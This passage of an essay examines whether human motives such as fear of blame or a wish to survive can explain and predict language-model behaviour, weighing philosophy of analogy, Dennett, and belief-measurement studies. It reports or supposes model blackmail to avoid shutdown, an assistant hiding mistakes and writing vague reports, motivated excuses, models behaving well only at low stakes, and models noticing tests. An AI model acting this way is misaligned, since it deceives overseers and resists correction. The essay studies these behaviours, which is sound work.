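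The models' excuses are better evidence of a humanlike process. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated rather than real. Järviniemi and colleagues think this pattern supports the hypothesis of *motivated reasoning*, in which a desired conclusion shapes how somebody weighs the evidence.

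One-sided errors are a sign of motivated reasoning in people, but a model could make them for another reason. Developers train and test models largely in artificial environments, so a model may have learned to expect that the people it meets in a hacking exercise are simulated. It would then make mistakes that favor this conclusion, whether or not they helped with the task. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations with an exercise that the model could complete only if the maintainer were real. Motivated reasoning should then lead to bad arguments that he is real, while a learned expectation should still lead to bad arguments that he is simulated.

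## Which kind of match an argument from human motives needs

People who explain a model's blackmail by a wish to survive, or its bad excuses by motivated reasoning, are arguing by analogy with human beings. The argument has four steps:

1. In the situations that researchers have observed, the model acts as people do.
2. People act this way because they have a certain motive, M.
3. The model therefore has M, or something like it.
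4. In a new situation, the model will therefore act as people with M would.

Suppose an AI assistant in an accounts office hides its mistakes from the manager. Employees who do this are often afraid of blame. Someone might conclude that the assistant is afraid of blame too and predict that it will admit its mistakes if the manager promises not to punish anyone for reporting an error.

Any step after the first can fail even if the assistant behaves exactly like the employees. The employees may hide mistakes out of embarrassment, in which case step 2 is wrong about their motive. The assistant may hide them because its training rewarded reports that sounded successful, so step 3 doesn't follow. And even if the assistant does fear blame, it might not believe the manager's promise, in which case the prediction in step 4 would be wrong.

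### What each criterion can support

Accuracy gives almost no support to step 3, because the task determines the right answer. An honest bookkeeper and one who dreads an audit both file correct accounts, so we can't tell from the accounts which motive produced them.

Shared errors are stronger evidence of a shared process than shared correct answers, since coincidence rarely explains peculiar errors. For motives, the equivalent of a peculiar error is an act that serves the motive but otherwise makes no sense. For example, a frightened employee may hide a slip that would have taken a minute to fix. If the assistant does the same, it probably isn't just trying to save the manager's time. But it could have learned the habit from text about frightened employees, just as it could have learned human fallacies from text.

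Population match helps to show whose conduct the model resembles. In an office where 30% of employees always hide their mistakes and the rest never do, an assistant that hides its mistakes in 30% of runs resembles the office as a whole but no individual employee. Step 4 requires a forecast based on the people who have M, and a population match gives no reason to think that the assistant resembles those people in particular.

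A mechanism match in every detail would establish step 3, but that requirement is too strict. Da Pelo and colleagues quote Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener's remark that the "best material model of a cat is another, or preferably the same, cat".

Such a strict standard would also rule out useful comparisons between species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes how in 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, as morphine does, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people confirmed it. The inference was correct even though mice and people differ in many ways.

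### Why a similarity needs a cause behind it

Philosophers of science have tried to work out which differences spoil an analogy. Mary Hesse, whose 1966 account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, put the two things being compared in the columns of a table:

| Employee | Assistant |
|---|---|
| Hides mistakes | Hides mistakes |
| Writes vague reports after an error | Writes vague reports after an error |
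| Owns up after a promise of no punishment | Unknown |

Similarities run across the table. Hesse holds that an argument by analogy also depends on causal connections that run down a column, and that there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause operates in the other column. Fear of blame could produce everything in the employee's column. If something else produces the first two rows in the assistant's column, those rows give little reason to expect the third.

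Without such a connection, even neat similarities don't support the inference. In Peter Achinstein's example, "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody would infer from this that line segments of the same length do too.

But Hesse's condition may be too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including colour, a crooked path and a sulphurous smell. He guessed that lightning would share a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal. He knew of no cause linking the thirteenth property to the others, but his argument was still plausible because the properties went together consistently. A defender of human analogies could argue the same way about models, which share far more than twelve behaviours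 with people.

This defence is much weaker for models than it was for lightning. Nobody had designed lightning to resemble the sparks in Franklin's laboratory, so the resemblance suggested that the two had something in common. But we should expect a model trained to write as people do to resemble them in many ways, whatever goes on inside it. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine known properties out of ten, we can expect them to agree in about nine-tenths of the rest. That would require the known properties to be something like a random sample, but for a language model they are the properties that training selected.

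In 2010, Paul Bartha proposed two conditions that work better than counting similarities. The known similarities must be clearly connected, in the familiar case, to the feature being predicted, and no known difference may break that connection in the new case. An employee who fears blame may lose pay or a good reputation, while the assistant has no salary and may remember nothing of today's work tomorrow. This difference defeats the argument if M is a fear of losing one's income, but it hardly matters if M is a tendency to avoid disapproval during a conversation. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to say what M is before deciding which differences count.

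An analogy can also have the more modest purpose of showing that an idea deserves testing. Franklin ended his list with "Let the experiment be made." The argument from human motives is good enough for this purpose, because it suggests what to change in an experiment and what to look for.

### Matching the role of a motive

A middle position between matching outputs and matching every detail requires the model's goals and beliefs to have the same causal role as a person's. For example, fear of blame makes an employee hide mistakes when blame seems likely and report them when it doesn't. If hiding mistakes is impossible, the fear may lead the employee to accuse a colleague or refuse difficult work. Any internal state that does all this has the role of fear of blame, whether it consists of brain activity or numbers in a computer.

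Counterfactual tests can check for such a role. One measure is how much an expectation of blame changes the rate of hiding mistakes:

$$\Delta = P(\text{hides} \mid \text{do(expects blame)}) - P(\text{hides} \mid \text{do(expects no blame)})$$

The word "do" means that researchers create the expectation themselves. Employees who already expect no blame might differ from the others in ways that also affect their honesty. Here are some invented results:

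| | Expects blame | Expects no blame | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Assistant A | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| Assistant B | 30% | 5% | 25 points |

When everyone expects blame, Assistant A hides mistakes exactly as often as the employees do, but blame has almost no effect on its conduct. Assistant B hides mistakes only half as often as the employees, so its output doesn't match theirs. It is still the better candidate for an argument from fear of blame, because its conduct depends on blame in much the same way as theirs does.

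One such result isn't enough, because an assistant that tries to please whoever spoke last would also own up after the manager's promise. Researchers would need to change the ways the assistant can avoid blame, and then the job, to see whether the same motive still predicts its behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for beliefs and desires in both internal representations and dispositions to act. Changing the situation in these ways tests the dispositions, and interventions such as adding a "desperate" vector test the representations.

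Richardson and colleagues also argue for a grade between weak equivalence and Pylyshyn's full standard, which they rename "hard equivalence". Under their intermediate standard, two systems match if their problem solving has the same seven features, even if they implement those features differently. The features include revising failed attempts, holding off while the evidence is unclear, and deciding which problems are worth solving. A honeybee swarm looking for a nest has several of these features. Scouts inspect sites and recruit others by dancing, other signals stop recruitment to rival sites, and the swarm commits to one site only as evidence accumulates.

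Their proposal shows that a middle grade can be specific enough to measure. For example, an experimenter can introduce new information halfway through a task and see whether the solver changes its approach. But the seven features mostly describe how a solver works, and two colleagues with opposite goals could share all of them. An argument from motives needs a match that is about as specific and also covers what the system is trying to achieve.

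The feature closest to a motive is deciding which problems are worth solving. Richardson and colleagues find that no current type of AI agent really does this, because a person sets the objective. Many apparent motives would then be goals that a person assigned. But not all of them can be, since in the contrastive-belief experiment the late version of o3 sided with its grader even when it had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite.

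### Beliefs are easier to find than goals

A motive produces actions only in combination with beliefs, and there is now fairly good evidence that capable models have states that play the role of beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked three questions about how likely something was and 13 that required a decision, such as whether to accept a bet on it.

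The researchers assumed that a single number, $z$, represents how strongly the model believes the claim in question. They estimated $z$ from some of the answers and used it to predict others. For decisions that require a certain level of confidence, $\tau$, one version of their formula was

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{act}) = \alpha + \beta\big[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau)\big]$$

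where logit converts a probability into the logarithm of its odds. The further the belief rises above the required level, the more likely the model is to act. A bet that gains two points or loses one breaks even at a probability of one-third, so $\tau$ is 1/3.

For the most capable models, the predictions ordered outcomes correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. They remained accurate when the researchers fitted the formula to two areas or two styles of question and tested it on a third. Weaker models were less consistent and often required more confidence to place a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. The strongest models' reports, bets and decisions all fitted the same belief. Smolin and Wilder present this as a finding about prediction only, and warn that models may implement beliefs differently from people.

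The researchers also had two models reason in writing before answering. Typically, about half the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case depended on which reasoning it had happened to write. A belief inferred from one run is therefore an imperfect guide to the next, which is a further difficulty for step 4.

Goals are harder to identify. In this study the questions largely supplied them, for example by stating the payoffs of a bet. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually guess an animal's goal, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. No comparable list exists for language models. When both the goal and the belief are unknown, many combinations of the two could explain the same act. Our assistant may expect blame and want to avoid it, or it may believe that the manager prefers good news and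 want to please him.

A well-chosen change in belief can distinguish a desire to please the manager from a fear of punishment. Suppose the assistant learns that the manager is glad to hear about mistakes but punishes them anyway. An assistant that wants to please him should now admit its mistakes, while one that fears punishment should keep quiet.

### How much a test is worth

As with shared errors, a test is informative only if the rival explanations predict its result differently. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that the assistant has something like fear of blame and that it merely imitates employees it has read about. Both explanations predict with probability 0.9 that it will hide a mistake. After it does so, the probability of fear is

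$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.5$$

The observation has changed nothing. In a better test, the predicted probabilities are 0.8 if the assistant fears blame and 0.2 if it is imitating. If it behaves as predicted, the probability of fear becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

If it doesn't, the probability falls to 20%. The final probability also depends on the initial one, so a researcher who had given fear only a 10% chance would end up at about 31% after the same successful test.

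This affects the forecast in step 4. Suppose that in a new situation the assistant will shift blame to a colleague with probability 0.9 if it fears blame and 0.3 if it is imitating. If the two explanations are equally likely, the forecast is 60%. The successful test raises the probability of fear to 0.8, and the forecast rises to 78% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3). Without the test, watching the assistant hide another thousand mistakes would leave the forecast at 60% if both explanations predict each one equally well.

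Designing a test with probabilities as far apart as 0.8 and 0.2 is the difficult part. The manager's promise is a poor choice because people in stories often confess after such promises, and an imitator could copy them. Training the assistant on invented documents that mention that nobody reads reports filed under a certain code would be better. No employee in its training text has reacted to that code, so if the assistant reported its mistakes openly under the code and hid them elsewhere, simple copying would be an unlikely explanation.

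A second test that distinguished the explanations equally well would raise the probability from 0.8 to about 0.94, but only if it were independent of the first. A model might pass two versions of the same story because of the same clue.

### Dennett and predictable behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would object to treating a motive as something hidden that behaviour merely points to. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes the intentional strategy, in which an observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. On his view, if this strategy reliably predicts a great deal of the system's behaviour, the system has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense. Step 3 then requires no separate evidence about mechanism.

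Dennett imagines attributing to a lectern the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there. We would correctly predict that the lectern won't move, but everybody knew that already. Similarly, attributing a wish to survive to a model must do more than fit the blackmail after the fact. It must let us predict something that we couldn't have predicted without it.

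Dennett also denies that motives exist only in an observer's interpretation. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. They would still miss something real if they didn't see that countless different movements would have placed the same order for shares. Dennett thinks the success of the strategy doesn't settle whether the brain contains a separate part for each belief. But he thinks versatile behaviour tightly limits what can be inside, because a system's complexity tends to grow explosively as it gains abilities. On this view, nothing like Block's stored table of conversations could produce such behaviour in practice.

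If Dennett is right, we can ascribe motives to a model without showing that it works like a brain, but those motives need not be human. With people, he starts from a standard list of desires that includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. He explains the strategy's success by evolution, which designed people to want what they ought to want. Language models have a different history, and the desire that best predicts their behaviour may be one that few people have, such as a desire for a grader's approval. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) chooses the approach most favourable to the models and still concludes that they have only a limited range of mental states.

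### The actress who predicts drunks

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the move from step 1 to step 3 in *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. Learning this doesn't make her drunk. Drunkenness would make her predictions worse, since she might mix up drunk Alice and drunk Carol. She stays sober even when she acts out a prediction. They argue that a model can similarly learn to write as angry people do without being angry.

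They accept that people often predict anger by imagining being angry themselves. That works because human brains share a basic structure, but a language model starts with nothing like a human mind to use as a template. They also accept that a machine could have a humanlike mental state, but they argue that training a model to predict people gives no reason to expect one.

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia observes that a network trained to predict the answers to clock arithmetic ends up doing clock arithmetic. Doomimir answers that doing arithmetic takes only knowledge, while someone can know how nice people behave without being nice. Simplicia replies that for safety it doesn't matter whether an actress playing a drunk is really drunk, as long as she stays in character.

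Motives fall somewhere between the two examples. The actress is better off sober because drunkenness would impair everything she does, whereas a goal can be confined to one character. To predict what a frightened clerk will do in an unfamiliar situation, it helps to represent what the clerk fears and work out what follows. The "desperate" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to work like this, since it tracked the emotions of whichever character the text was about. The actress comparison is therefore a good objection to the claim that the model itself is afraid, but a weaker one to the claim that the character it plays acts from something that functions like fear.

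Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build a theory on this distinction in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that models learn to simulate many characters in the first stage of training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They recommend reasoning about the Assistant in human terms. Under this theory, step 3 ascribes the motive to the Assistant, and step 4 holds as long as the model keeps playing that character. They also ask whether understanding the Assistant is enough to understand the model's behaviour. If it isn't, a prediction based on the Assistant's motives could fail without warning.

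Simplicia asks Doomimir what the actress comparison predicts about a model's behaviour in new situations. He replies that a con man may repay a loan of $5 so that the lender will trust him with more. An honest borrower would repay it too, so the lender learns almost nothing, just as in the example where both probabilities were 0.9. A loan of $5,000 would be more informative, but the lender could lose the money. If a model behaved well only until the stakes were high enough, safe behavioural tests would not reveal its motive, and researchers would have to look for it inside the model. This applies only to models that can tell low stakes from high stakes, but some current models already write that they may be in a test.

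### What each use requires

Someone who only wants to forecast a model's routine work can skip steps 2 and 3. If the assistant hid 20 of its 1,000 mistakes during a trial with ordinary invoices, it will probably hide about 20 of the next 1,000. This forecast requires a reliable record of the model's own behavior but no resemblance to people. Human data are useful mainly as a substitute for a missing record.

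Such a forecast holds only under conditions like those tested. Dennett notes that anyone can tell from the face of an alarm clock when it will ring, but not after someone has filled it with liquid helium. The limits are harder to see with a model, where a longer task or a new version may be enough to make the forecast fail. In the replay of the UK AISI incident, most of the models often carried out attacks that they called harmful when asked, so a record of good answers to questions is not enough to predict conduct during a task.

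Forecasting in new situations requires a match in causal role, and the tests have to vary whatever will differ in the new situation. Before moving the assistant to a job where it could blame a colleague, its developers should test it in other situations where it can shift blame. They need evidence that it will keep playing the same character, but not that it uses the same steps as a brain. Without such tests, the forecast should stay close to the 60% that comes from taking both explanations seriously.

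Explaining behavior by a motive requires the most evidence. The claim that the assistant hid a mistake because it feared blame implies that a state with the role of fear was active in that run, and that the assistant would probably have reported the mistake without it. Tests across many runs can make this plausible, but the best evidence about a particular run would come from finding the state, suppressing it and seeing the assistant report the mistake. Dennett would accept a pattern that predicts behavior well, but it would still have to predict better than an assigned goal, a familiar story or a history of rewards. The explanation should also claim no more than the evidence supports. A successful intervention could show that expecting disapproval made the assistant hide its mistake, but still leave open whether "afraid" is the right word.
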